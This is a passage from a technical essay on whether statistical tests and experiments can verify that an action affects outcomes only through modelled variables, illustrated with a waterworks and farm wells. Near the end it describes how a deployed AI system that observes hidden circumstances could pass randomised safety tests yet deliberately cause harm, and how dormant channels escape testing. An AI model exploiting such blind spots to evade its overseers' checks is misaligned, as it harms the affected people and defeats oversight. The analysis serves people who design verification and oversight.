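Shah and Peters's proof starts from a world in which the schedule, A, affects the well by a path that bypasses the pressure, M. They construct an altered world by cutting off the digits of M at some distant place and appending those of A. For example, a pressure of 3.217405 bar becomes 3.2174051 under the new schedule and 3.2174050 under the old. Anyone who knows the altered pressure to its last digit also knows the schedule, so the schedule adds no information about the well and conditional independence holds. The pressures have changed by less than a millionth of a bar, so a test that often rejects in the original world would often reject in the altered one too, where rejecting is a false alarm. As the test may raise false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time, it can reject no more often than that in the original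 world. A test could be designed to check the last digits, but there are many ways to hide A in them, and any given test will miss at least one.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a shorter proof that quantifies the resemblance for tests that are valid for all distributions. It starts with a long list of N records drawn from the world with the unmodelled path. Since M is continuous, no two records have the same pressure. In a second world, every trial picks a record at random from this list. The pressure then identifies the record, and therefore both the schedule and the state of the well, so conditional independence holds trivially and the test may reject at most 5 per cent of the time. But n draws from the list behave like n fresh draws from the original world unless the same record comes up twice, which has probability at most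 n(n − 1)/2N. With 1,000 trials and a list of a billion records, this is 0.0005, so the test's power in the original world is at most 5.05 per cent. Because N can be made arbitrarily large, the power is in fact at most 5 per cent.

For variables with finitely many values, experiments can refute screening off but not verify it. When M is continuous, as pressure is, a test with a controlled false alarm rate cannot even refute it unless the engineers add an assumption, because no data can distinguish an effect that bypasses the pressure from one that runs through the pressure's seventh decimal place. The engineers could reasonably assume that no farm's well responds to the seventh decimal place, but they would need grounds other than the test for this claim about wells.

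### Finite precision and pointwise level

A weaker requirement is that the test be *consistent*, meaning that for each distribution, the probability of the right verdict approaches 1 as records accumulate, however slowly for some distributions. The hypothesis that a rare channel is absent has a consistent test.

*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, no finite-precision test of conditional independence is consistent when M varies continuously. Such a test uses instruments that report a value with a margin of error, and it gives a verdict only if every value within the margin would lead to the same verdict. Otherwise it requires a finer measurement or returns no verdict.

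Passing a conditional independence test does not confirm independence, mainly because every distribution has both conditionally independent and dependent distributions arbitrarily close to it in the weak topology. To find an independent one nearby, approximate the distribution by a finite list of points and shift them slightly until no two share a value of M. Each value of M then determines A and W, which makes them conditionally independent given M. A test can sometimes tell hypotheses apart despite such closeness, as Boeken and colleagues show with an artificial pair of hypotheses about a coin's bias. But they prove that this cannot happen when the hypotheses together cover all distributions of A, M and W.

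Boeken and colleagues recover a consistent test by assuming *equicontinuity*, a limit set in advance on how fast the distribution of A given M = m may change as m changes. At the waterworks, this means the share of days with the new schedule cannot jump between 3.2174050 and 3.2174051 bar. A limit on the distribution of W given M would also work. The recovered test also controls false alarms uniformly. Since equicontinuity is itself testable, Boeken and colleagues call the result assumption-free "in a precise sense". However, the distributions that respect the limit form a closed set, so data can refute equicontinuity with controlled error but not verify it. The procedure eventually reaches the right answer, but when the operator has to decide, it could still have missed a violation on a finer scale than the spacing of the records.

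In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) drops the restriction to finite precision and considers tests with *pointwise* level. A test has pointwise level 5 per cent if its false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5 per cent or below for each conditionally independent distribution, though there may be no single sample size that is enough for all of them. Many everyday tests guarantee only this, including the t-test, which checks whether an average is zero. Among all distributions with finite variance, no test of that hypothesis has both uniform level and useful power, but the t-test has pointwise level and eventually detects any nonzero average. Two published arguments, from 2011 and 2012, implied that the same is possible for conditional independence, but both contained errors.

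Sutherland proves that for any test with pointwise level 5 per cent, and any margin however small, some dependent distribution keeps the test's limiting power at or below 5 per cent plus that margin. The proof takes a sequence of conditionally independent distributions that come ever closer to a dependent one and mixes diluted copies of them into a single distribution. With enough data, the test must reject this mixture no more than about 5 per cent of the time, so it also has low power against some mixture in which the dependent distribution replaces one of the components.

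Some power does return. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence, Δ, that lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0 exactly when conditional independence holds, and gives an estimator that converges to it for every distribution. The test rejects with a probability that rises with the estimate, and its limiting power is

α + (1 − α) min(1, Δ/δ),

where α is the level and δ a threshold that the engineers choose. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a dependence of Δ = 0.02 gives a limiting power of 0.24, and any dependence of 0.1 or more gives 1. The engineers cannot lower δ towards zero as the records accumulate, because some conditionally independent distribution would then set off false alarms again and again. They also don't know how many records they need before the formula is accurate. For a rare channel, 500 clean trials establish a definite bound at a stated error rate, but a pass on this test gives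 no such bound at any particular sample size.

### False alarms and missed effects in practice

Tests of conditional independence often go wrong on ordinary data, even though real dependence is hardly ever hidden in the seventh decimal place. Shah and Peters' test, the *generalised covariance measure*, shows where errors can enter. It uses one regression to predict A from M and another to predict W from M, then subtracts the predictions from the actual values. It multiplies the two remainders for each record and averages the products. If A and W are independent given M, the average should be close to zero. Shah and Peters prove that the false-alarm rate is right in large samples if both regressions are good enough, which mainly requires the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records.

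*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies a popular test that has the generalised covariance measure as nearly a special case. It traces the test's frequent false alarms to errors in the regressions. If both regressions miss the same bend in a curve, the two remainders rise and fall together, and the test reports a dependence that does not exist. The paper also constructs a simple test that, given the true conditional means, controls false alarms at every sample size and, with enough data, detects any dependence. The difficulty for tests of this type is therefore entirely in estimating how A and W vary with M.

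Missed effects should worry a safety engineer more. Regression errors can cause these too. The average product contains the true covariance plus the average product of the two regressions' errors, and these can offset each other when they have opposite signs. The generalised covariance measure can also miss an effect when the regressions are perfect. Suppose half of all days have low pressure and half have high pressure, with both schedules equally common at each. The new schedule makes a dry well 10 percentage points more likely on low-pressure days and 10 points less likely on high-pressure days. These effects cancel in the average, so the data pass the test about 95 per cent of the time, however many records there are. But the schedule still shifts W once M is fixed, so d in the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d is 0.1.

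Giving different weights to different values of M can expose such an effect. He and colleagues find that the weighting is vital to a test's power, but that their method of choosing it can cause more false alarms. An engineer who tunes the test to miss fewer effects may therefore have less reason to trust it when it reports one.

### Coarse, smooth and randomised cases

The impossibility results do not apply when M is discrete. The permutation test controls false alarms at every sample size, and Sutherland proves that some test with the same control also detects every dependence as the sample grows. Rounding M to make it discrete is often legitimate, because the bound on TV(W) holds for any M that screens off the action. If the verifier's proof concerns pressure to the nearest tenth of a bar, the engineers need to test whether this rounded pressure screens off the schedule from the well. If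 the test then rejected because the finer digits had some effect, the warning would be correct.

Rounding works less well when M has many components. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on a version of the impossibility theorem for discrete M, in which a test's power is at most its significance level plus the probability that some value of M occurs more than once. The waterworks model has four quantities, and rounding each to one of 100 values gives 100 million combinations. If these were equally likely, 1,000 trials would have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of any repeat, so a test at the 5 per cent level would have power of at most 5.5 per cent. Real readings cluster, so repeats are more common than that. But with the millions of quantities that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, probably no two trials would match.

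If the law of A given M changes smoothly, engineers can also shuffle the schedules among days whose pressures are nearly equal. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is then at most

α + L h √(2n),

where h is the width of the pressure bins and L limits how fast the law of A changes with M, measured by the Hellinger distance between distributions. L can come from knowledge of the noise. Suppose a coin toss picks the schedule, the pressure varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and the new schedule shifts its mean by 0.01 bar. Bayes's rule then implies that the probability of the new schedule, given the pressure, changes by at most 0.25 per bar, which makes L about 0.18 per bar. With 10,000 trials, bins 0.0004 bar wide add at most one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. Most pressures fall within a range of 0.6 bar, so there are about 1,500 bins with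 an average of nearly seven records each, which leaves enough to shuffle.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) describes a test that lets the engineers form the bins after seeing the values of M, for instance by pairing neighbouring records. It shows that, under a smoothness assumption, even bins of two records lose at most a constant amount of power. These methods work well for one quantity, but with four quantities and 10,000 records, even the nearest neighbours may be far apart. Smoothness below the scale of the bins also remains an assumption, which the engineers would have to defend from what they know about pumps and turbulence.

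Engineers can also get around this problem if they know the probability distribution of A given M. They can then redraw the action in each record from that distribution, leave M and W unchanged, and compare the statistic from the real data with those from the redrawn data. This test is valid for any M, continuous or not. Medical researchers often know this distribution. For example, if M is a patient's age and a coin toss assigns the treatment, the probability of treatment is one half at every age.

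At the waterworks a coin toss does not supply it, because M responds to A. Write p(m) and p0(m) for the probabilities of pressure m under the new and old schedules. If the schedules are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(new schedule | M = m) = p(m) / (p(m) + p0(m)).

In the earlier example, the pressure was low on 3 per cent of days under the new schedule and 2 per cent under the old, and high on 1.5 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. The probability of the new schedule is therefore 3/5 on a low-pressure day and 3/7 on a high-pressure day. If the engineers redrew schedules by tossing a fair coin, they would also erase the link between schedule and pressure. The test might then reject conditional independence merely because the schedule affects the pressure, which nobody disputes.

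The engineers could apply the formula using the world model's predictions of p and p0. If these predictions are right, the engineers have the law they need, and they have trusted the model only about the quantities it represents. Errors in the predictions can produce false alarms or hide real effects. Forcing M to chosen values would be a different experiment, with its own difficulties.

A test can also pass because M reveals the action. If the model records the electricity use of each well, each value of M may occur under only one schedule. In that case, shuffling within groups changes nothing, so the test always passes, even if a large unmodelled path exists. The bound is also uninformative, because TV(M) is 1.

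### Effects that cancel

Suppose the engineers knew, without statistical error, that A and W are conditionally independent given M in a randomised trial. They would then have screening off for every value of M that both actions can produce, and with it the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M). But to infer that no unmodelled path exists, they would also need *faithfulness*, the assumption that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence. More exactly, a distribution is faithful to a causal graph if its only independencies, conditional or otherwise, are those that the graph alone implies.

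A linear example shows how faithfulness can fail. Let C be a hidden common cause that is independent of the action, and let

M = A + C,

W = M + bA + cC + noise.

The coefficient b measures the direct effect of the action on W, so an unmodelled path exists whenever b is not zero. Since C = M − A, we can substitute for C in the second equation:

W = (1 + c)M + (b − c)A + noise.

With M fixed, each unit of the action shifts W by b − c, which is zero if b = c.

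| b (direct effect of A) | c (direct effect of C) | Coefficient on A given M | Unmodelled path? | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | passes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | rejects |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | no | rejects |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | yes | passes |

The test gives the wrong answer about the path in the last two rows. In the third row, there is no such path, but conditioning on M creates an association between A and C, and C affects W, so the test finds dependence. In the fourth row, the path exists, but the association through C exactly offsets the direct effect, so the test finds independence.

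b and c can be equal for a physical reason. Suppose the schedule spills water into a ditch, where it mixes with rain. M is the water level at a gauge downstream, and W is the damp in a cellar beside the ditch. Some of the water also seeps through the soil into the cellar upstream of the gauge. A litre of spilled water seeps as well as a litre of rain, so b = c.

The bound still holds in the fourth row, because it requires only screening off. But if somebody later builds a drain that keeps rain out of the soil, c drops to zero and the coefficient on A becomes 2. A guarantee that relied on the test would then fail, even though the schedule and the model had not changed. If there had been no unmodelled path, a change in c alone could not have created one.

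### How common cancellation is

In the linear example, cancellation requires b to equal c exactly. The pairs (b, c) that satisfy this form a line in a plane, and a line has no area, so values drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never cancel. Earlier theorems established the same for all linear Gaussian networks and for networks of discrete variables. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026) extends the result to many other parametric families. It also shows that, for networks with no restrictions on the distributions, the faithful distributions form a dense open set in total variation distance. This means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful. The results also cover networks with unobserved variables such as C.

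"Typical" here describes the space of possible distributions. We can't infer from it how often cancellations occur in real systems, where the coefficients are not random draws. In the ditch example, b = c because the same physics governs both kinds of water.

Near-cancellation also causes trouble, and it is not rare even when the coefficients are drawn at random. Let A, C and the noise be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let b = 2 and c = 1.99. This distribution is faithful, but the coefficient on A given M is only 0.01. With 10,000 records, a standard regression test at the 5 per cent level rejects independence about 11 per cent of the time. The engineers would need about 157,000 records for an 80 per cent chance of finding the dependence, although the action's direct effect is 200 times as large as that coefficient.

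Feedback control is designed to cancel effects. Boeken, Forré and Mooij mention in a footnote a thermostat that turns up the heating when somebody opens a window, offsetting the cooling so that the room temperature stays the same. The farm might have an automatic pump that refills its well from a deeper bore whenever the level falls. The pump would then replace the water that the new schedule drains, leaving little or no association between the schedule and the well's level at any value of M.

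How exact the cancellation is depends on the controller. One that responds in proportion to the deviation, with strength k, reduces a steady disturbance to 1/(1 + k) of its size. With k = 99, one per cent of the effect remains, and detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many records as detecting the full effect. A controller that keeps adjusting until no deviation remains removes a steady disturbance entirely. Engineers should therefore expect effects to cancel almost exactly where such controllers operate, even if this is unusual in networks generally. The cancellation lasts only while the pump has spare capacity. During that time, the effect hidden in the water level would show up in the farmer's electricity use.

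## What experiments on actions and modelled variables can show

Conditional independence tests use whatever values the modelled variables happen to take. Engineers who can also set those variables can run a stronger test. They hold M at a chosen value m, choose randomly between the actions a and a0, and compare W under the two. Setting M cuts every arrow into it, so the action can no longer affect W through M. If W still depends on the action, there must be an unmodelled path.

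### Forcing the modelled variables

In the ditch example, W was the damp in a cellar, M the water level at a gauge downstream, and C the rain. Comparing days with the same water level could mislead the engineers about the seepage. Suppose they instead hold the level at m with a sluice. Then

W = m + bA + cC + noise.

A coin toss picks the action, so the action is independent of the rain. The average change in W per unit of action is therefore b, the direct effect, whatever the value of c.

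This works only if the forcing leaves everything else as it was. A sluice may back water up towards the cellar, and back up more of it when the action releases more water. The damp would then respond to the action through the sluice, and the engineers would report a path that exists only during the experiment. A pump that held the level down by draining the ditch above the cellar could hide a real path.

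If W does not respond, the result applies only to the values of M the engineers tried and the outcomes they recorded. If they always held the pressure at normal, they would miss a path that opens only at low pressure. Trying every value is rarely practical. Suppose the well runs dry on about half of all days. For a single value of M, the engineers need about 1,570 days under each schedule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points with a test at the 5 per cent level. The waterworks model has four quantities, and ten settings of each give 10,000 combinations, so testing them all separately would take about 86,000 years. The engineers could vary the settings at random and pool the results, which takes far fewer days but reveals only the average effect.

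Forcing M also tests only the no-path premise. In the fair-coin example, where M = A xor C and W = M xor C, the test correctly finds no unmodelled path, because W is a fair coin under either action once the engineers set M. But the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M) still fails when nobody forces M. To detect the coin, the engineers also need the earlier comparison between cases where they set M and cases where M happened to take the same value.

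The operator needs to know whether the effects run through M in order to rely on proofs about M for schedules that nobody has tried. For the two schedules in a trial, anyone who can record W can compare it directly and ignore M.

### Full mediation when nobody can force M

Economists often face the same problem because they cannot set people's choices. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how open other men were to women working outside the home. They told a randomly chosen group of men what the others thought. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-search service. More of the informed men signed up, and in the following months more of their wives applied for jobs. The information may have increased applications only through the service, or it may also have had a lasting effect on attitudes.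 Here A is the information, M is signing up, and W is applying for a job three to five months later.

In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2026) show how to test this without forcing anyone to sign up. Let W(a, m) be the outcome a person would have under treatment a and mediator value m. Their *sharp null of full mediation* is the hypothesis that W(1, m) = W(0, m) for every person and every m. This is the no-path premise applied to each person.

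If the sharp null is true, the randomised information is an *instrument* for the effect of signing up (M) on job applications (W). An instrument is a variable that is assigned by chance, changes M, and affects W only through M. Economists use instruments to estimate the effect of M on W when the two share hidden causes, and they had already worked out which data would contradict the assumptions behind an instrument. Kwon and Roth apply those checks to mechanisms.

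Assume that the information never puts anyone off signing up. Now consider the couples who do not sign up but in which the wife applies for a job. The information can take couples out of this group, because some sign up on account of it. Under the sharp null it cannot bring any in. A couple that doesn't sign up when informed would not have signed up otherwise either, so its M is the same in both cases, and therefore so is its W. Hence

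P(W = 1, M = 0 | A = 1) ≤ P(W = 1, M = 0 | A = 0).

The argument doesn't depend on comparing people who signed up with people who didn't, so it remains valid even if some hidden trait, such as ambition, affects both signing up and applying. In the sample of 284 people, the inequality was violated, with a p-value of 0.02. The information must have reached some women by another route.

The size of the violation gives a lower bound on how many cases the other route affects. Suppose that the new pump schedule can lower the pressure from normal to low but never raise it. The pressure is normal and the well is dry on 5 per cent of days under the old schedule and 9 per cent under the new one. Every day with normal pressure under the new schedule would also have had normal pressure under the old one. So on at least 4 per cent of days, the schedule changed the state of the well without changing the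 pressure. If the pressure is normal on 80 per cent of days under the new schedule, this happens on at least one in twenty of those days. If the new schedule also raised the pressure from low to normal on 1 per cent of days, those days could account for one of the four percentage points, and the lower bound would fall to 3 per cent. If it did so on 4 per cent of days, the lower bound would be zero.

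For the Saudi experiment, Kwon and Roth estimate that the information affected at least 11 per cent of the couples who would never have signed up. Its average effect on them was between 0.11 and 0.18, compared with 0.12 in the whole sample. For couples who would have signed up in any case, the lower bound on the share affected was zero. The 11 per cent estimate relies on the assumption that the information put nobody off signing up, but the bound stays positive until the men it put off make up 7 per cent of the sample, or one for every three who signed up because of it.

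The method relies on cases where the action leaves M unchanged. It has the most power when the action moves M in few cases, and none if the data are consistent with M having moved in every case. A verifier's proof that TV(M) is small does not show that M moved in few cases, because TV(M) measures the change in the distribution of M. In the fair-coin example, TV(M) is zero although the action flips M every time. An engineer who assumed that the action could only push M upwards would conclude from TV(M) = 0 that M never moved, and the test would then indicate an unmodelled path that does not exist. The engineer would still be right to distrust the bound, since it misses the action's effect on M in individual cases.

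The same reasoning also gives the bound without assuming causal sufficiency. If there is no unmodelled path, W can change only in cases where M changes. So TV(W) is at most the share of cases in which the action changes M, even if there are hidden common causes. When M has two values and the action can push it in only one direction, this share is exactly TV(M). With more values, it may be larger. In an example from Kwon and Roth, M has three ordered values, and the treatment moves 20 per cent of the probability from the lowest to the highest. This could mean that 20 per cent of people moved straight from the lowest to the highest, or that 20 per cent moved from the lowest to the middle and another 20 per cent from the middle to the highest. TV(M) is 0.2 either way, but in the second case M changed for 40 per cent of people.

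### What a pass is worth

Kwon and Roth also re-examined an experiment in Pakistan that gave cognitive behavioural therapy to depressed mothers. Seven years later, the treated women had more control over their household's money and were more likely to work outside the home. The original researchers suggested two mechanisms, a grandmother living in the household and a better relationship with the husband. The test rejected each as a full explanation, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. These p-values deserve some caution, because the experiment assigned treatment to only 40 clusters of women. In simulations of the grandmother case with 40 clusters, the test wrongly rejected a full explanation 15 per cent of the time instead of 5.

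For the two mechanisms together, the p-value was 0.65. Kwon and Roth point out that this does not rule out other mechanisms, and their point estimate was still that the therapy affected at least 7 per cent of women whose values of both mediators it left unchanged. Passing the test with a small sample is also weak evidence. In simulated data matched to the Saudi experiment, their preferred test detected the violation only 63 per cent of the time, and 19 per cent when they halved the difference between the treated and untreated groups.

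Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, did reject the pair of mechanisms, using a different test on the same two mediators in the same experiment (p = 0.013). The results do not conflict, because the hypotheses differ. Kwon and Roth test full mediation and allow M and W to have hidden common causes. Huber and colleagues test full mediation jointly with the assumption that M and W have no hidden common cause, given the recorded background variables. Their rejection could mean that the therapy worked by a third route, or that something unrecorded, such as a woman's physical health, affected both her marriage and her finances.

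For the operator of the waterworks, the joint hypothesis is closer to what the bound requires, since it includes both the no-path premise and causal sufficiency. Huber and colleagues prove that, if the treatment is random and faithfulness holds, the joint hypothesis is true exactly when A and W are conditionally independent given M and the background variables. This is again a conditional independence test, so the ditch in which seepage and rain cancel would still pass it. In practice, Huber and colleagues test only whether the average of W depends on A.

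In their simulations, when a direct effect made up 20 per cent of the total, the test rejected in 21 per cent of runs with 1,000 observations and in 84 per cent with 4,000. When a hidden common cause explained 20 per cent of the remaining variation in each of M and W, it rejected in 28 and 74 per cent of runs, respectively. A pass after 1,000 trials would therefore give an operator little evidence against a path that carried a fifth of the effect.

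Huber and colleagues also show that, in records where nobody randomised the action, the test can still detect a direct effect but not hidden causes that the action shares with M. In simulations with such a cause and no other fault, it rejected about 5 per cent of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. If the old logs at the waterworks passed the test, the verifier would still not know how the schedule affects the pressure, and so would not know whether the value of TV(M) was right.

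### Comparing a trial with the logs

Old logs are more useful when they can be compared with a randomised trial. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose computing the difference in average outcome between the two actions in each dataset, then testing whether the two differences are equal. Suppose the dispatchers used the eastern schedule mostly after heavy rain. In their logs, the well is dry on 10 per cent of days with the eastern schedule and 15 per cent of other days, so the schedule seems to lower the chance of a dry well by five points. In a trial where a coin toss decides the schedule, the figures are 20 and 12 per cent, so the schedule raises that chance by eight points. With enough days in both datasets, chance cannot explain the 13-point gap between these results. The gap shows that something influenced both the dispatchers' choices and the well, even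 if nobody recorded the rain.

When the gap is small, Liu and Xie suggest that a hidden common cause is probably absent, but this inference is much weaker. In their linear model, each hidden variable contributes to the gap its effect on the outcome multiplied by its association with the action. The contributions of two hidden variables, such as rain and the farm's own water use, can have opposite signs and offset each other. Liu and Xie also assume that the action has the same effect in both datasets. A trial during a drought could break this assumption and create a gap without any hidden common cause, or cancel a gap that a hidden common cause had produced.

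The comparison also concerns only common causes of A and W. To expose common causes of M and W the same way, the engineers would need a trial that randomised M, and somebody would again have to force M.

Hartwig, Tilling and Davey Smith (2024), in *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies*, point out that no statistical method can determine whether confounding exists without untestable assumptions. They add that falsification tests cannot provide positive evidence of its absence. Their own test can provide such evidence if one assumes faithfulness, meaning that effects do not cancel each other out. It looks for a background variable that is associated with the exposure but is not associated with the outcome once the exposure and the other background variables are held fixed. If the exposure and the outcome had a hidden common cause, holding the exposure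 fixed would link the background variable to that cause and so to the outcome. Under faithfulness, the absence of this link therefore implies that there is no hidden common cause.

Hartwig and colleagues tried this on 2,562 people born in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 1982, testing whether eight background variables account for all the confounding between body length at age two and IQ at 30. Tests using three of the variables (the mother's height, a genetic score for height, and birthweight) detected no remaining confounding. The researchers then removed the family's social and economic circumstances from the analysis. These almost certainly affect both growth and IQ, so a working test should now have detected confounding. The tests using the mother's height and the genetic score did, but the one using birthweight still did not, so its earlier result was little evidence that the eight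 variables were enough.

Engineers could borrow this check by deleting the pressure from M, which deliberately creates an unmodelled path, and seeing whether their test finds it. If the test misses the path, they should not rely on a pass with the pressure restored. If it finds the path, it can detect one of about that strength, though perhaps not a weaker one or one that works differently.

### Paths that every experiment on A, M and W misses

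Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, asks how much experiments can reveal when there may be hidden common causes. He compares two models of three variables, renamed A, M and W here, in which every variable is 0 or 1. In both models, one hidden variable influences A and W, and another influences M and W. The first model contains a direct path from A to W, while in the second A affects W only through M. The two models give exactly the same probabilities under passive observation and in every experiment that sets only one of the three variables.

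An experiment that sets A and M together can distinguish the two models. With M set to 1, the probability that W = 1 is 0.8 under both actions in the model without the direct path. In the model with the direct path, it is 0.8 under one action and 0.7775 under the other. The engineers would need about 5,200 trials of each action for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. No number of single-variable experiments would reveal it. At the waterworks, the corresponding experiment sets the schedule and all four modelled quantities at once.

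Even that experiment can miss a real path. Eberhardt's third model also has a direct path from A to W, but every possible experiment on A, M and W would give the same results as in the model without that path. The table gives the probability that W = 1 when an experimenter sets M to 1. The hidden variables u and v are independent fair coins.

| u | v | Under action 0 | Under action 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
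| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.775 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.825 | +0.025 |

The action changes the probability in every row, but the four changes add up to zero, so an experimenter who cannot observe u and v finds a probability of 0.80 under both actions. Once someone has set M, only one route from A to W remains, and its effects cancel across circumstances, whereas in the usual failure of faithfulness two routes cancel each other. An experimenter who also recorded u and v would find the path easily.

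Eberhardt concludes that experiments alone cannot be a gold standard for causal discovery, because what they can show depends on assumptions about the underlying model. For example, if every variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, experiments on single variables are enough to recover the whole graph, even with hidden common causes and without faithfulness. He grants that nobody knows how common the troublesome models are, and that they may be rare in practice. His third model requires the changes to balance exactly. If they balanced only approximately, a large enough experiment would detect a small average effect, but that average would understate how much the action matters in particular circumstances.

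### Studies that each leave out a variable

The experiments described so far recorded every variable of interest in the same trial. Often, though, different teams measure different variables. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference*, shows that combining such studies can leave a direct path undetected even when there are no hidden common causes, faithfulness holds and the studies have no statistical error.

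In his example, intelligence affects college admission through grades and through test scores, and researchers want to know whether it also has a direct effect. Suppose each study can measure only three of the four variables. A study that leaves out test scores finds intelligence and admission associated even among students with equal grades, because intelligence still affects admission through test scores. Similarly, a study that leaves out grades finds them associated among students with equal test scores. Researchers would see both results whether or not a direct effect exists. A single study of all four variables would show whether it does, because without a direct effect the association disappears among students with equal grades and test scores.

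The waterworks has the same structure with more branches. Suppose the schedule affects the farm through all four modelled quantities. Any study that omits one of them will find the schedule associated with the farm's outcome, because the schedule also affects the farm through the omitted quantity. To test for an unmodelled path by conditional independence, the engineers have to record the schedule, all four quantities and the outcome on the same days. If different contractors record pressure and chlorine on different days, more such records will not help.

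Piecemeal studies can miss more when each one measures fewer variables. Mayo-Wilson proves that with n variables, of which each study measures at most k, two theories can agree with every study even though one contains (n − k + 1)(n − k)/2 direct links that the other lacks. With ten variables and studies of five, that is 15 links. He also proves that studying the variables piecemeal loses no information if the true graph has fewer than 2k − 2 links. But the waterworks graph has at least eight links, one into and one out of each modelled quantity, so it falls just outside this guarantee even if each study measures five of its six variables. These results concern only which variables are independent of which. Measuring the strength of each effect can sometimes settle the question, for example if all the effects are linear.

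### Random test actions and an agent that observes the coin

In Eberhardt's third model, the action has no average effect because nobody chooses it in the light of u and v. A deployed AI system might do exactly that. The simplest case has only one hidden variable. Let C be a fair coin that the model omits, and let

W = A xor C,

with M playing no part. The action affects W directly, so the no-path premise is false.

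Suppose, for example, that a farmers' cooperative near the town pumps from the eastern aquifer on half of days and the western one on the other half, in no pattern the engineers know. If the town and the cooperative pump from the same aquifer, the farms run short of water. Let A be 1 when the town pumps from the east, C be 1 when the cooperative pumps from the west, and W be 1 when there is a shortage.

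| Town (A) | Cooperative (C) | Shortage (W) |
|---|---|---|
| west (0) | east (0) | no (0) |
| west (0) | west (1) | yes (1) |
| east (1) | east (0) | yes (1) |
| east (1) | west (1) | no (0) |

The engineers test the two schedules by tossing a coin to pick which one to use. Shortages occur on half of all days under either schedule, whatever value they set M to and however long they run the test. They conclude that the choice of schedule makes no difference to the farms, which is true when a coin toss picks the schedule.

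But a system that knows which aquifer the cooperative is pumping from can pick the other one every day to prevent shortages, or the cooperative's to cause them daily. It can thus control W with actions that each passed the test. Partial knowledge also gives it some control. If it guesses the cooperative's aquifer correctly 60 per cent of the time, it can cause shortages on either 60 or 40 per cent of days. In Eberhardt's third model, with M set to 1, an agent that observed u and v could move the probability of W = 1 anywhere between about 0.77 and 0.83, although every experiment gives 0.80.

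Randomisation misses this because it cuts any arrow from C to A, and in deployment the system's own observations restore that arrow. Random test actions therefore measure each action's average effect across circumstances, not what a system can do by matching its actions to circumstances.

One remedy is to include the system's own choices in the trial. Each morning, a coin toss decides whether the system or a random device will pick the schedule, and the engineers compare the overall frequency of shortages on the two kinds of day. If the system is using its knowledge of the cooperative to cause shortages, they occur on every day when it chooses and on half of the others. Liu and Xie's test would not detect this, because it compares the difference between the two schedules in each dataset. That difference is zero when the system chooses, since there is a shortage under both schedules, and it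 is also zero when the device chooses. This remedy also covers only what the system chose to do with its knowledge during the trial.

The other remedy is to record what the system can observe. Let o stand for its observations before it acts, and suppose that M screens off the action from W among cases with the same o. The earlier proof then applies within each value of o. Averaging over the values gives

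TV(W) ≤ Σ P(o) TV(M | o),

where TV(M | o) is the distance between the laws of M under the system's choices and under the baseline, among cases with observation o. This bound holds however cleverly the system uses its observations. In the example, its premise fails visibly as soon as the engineers record C. On days when the cooperative pumps from the east, there is a shortage exactly when the town does too, and a dozen such days would make this plain.

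The record has to include everything from which the system could infer C. If the cooperative follows a weekly rota, the system could infer C from a clock alone. A system with only thirty yes-or-no inputs can receive more than a billion different observations, so the engineers will seldom find two days with the same observation. They will need some other reason to believe that most of those inputs are unrelated to the farms.

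## Channels that act rarely or only under special conditions

A well-designed trial can miss an unmodelled path that acts too seldom. Suppose the waterworks' engineers choose each day's schedule by coin toss, record everything that matters and account for everything the system can observe. The trial may still end before the path has any effect. A *rare channel* is an unmodelled path that acts at random, with a small probability in each trial. A *dormant channel* is one that acts only under particular conditions, such as a drought during a pump repair.

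### A limit on every test

Suppose a rare channel changes what the engineers observe with probability p in each of n independent trials. Imagine two copies of the whole experiment that share the same coin tosses, weather and measurement errors, with the channel present in only one of them. The two records can differ only if the channel acts at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it never acts, the test receives the same data in both copies and gives the same verdict. So whenever the test reports a dependence in the copy with the channel, either it also raises a false alarm in the other copy or the channel has acted. A false alarm has probability at most α, the test's level. Therefore

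power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The bound applies to any test, because its derivation does not depend on what the test computes. If p is one in a million, n is 10,000 and α is 0.05, the power is at most about 0.06, barely above α. Reaching 80 per cent power against such a channel at this level requires at least about 1.4 million trials.

In 100 million deployed actions, the same channel would act about 100 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, which are used so heavily that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulations of deployment also lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

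Engineers who see no firings in n trials can still put an upper bound on p. The chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5 per cent when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. So if an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability is at most 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The table applies the rule to a planned deployment of 100 million actions.

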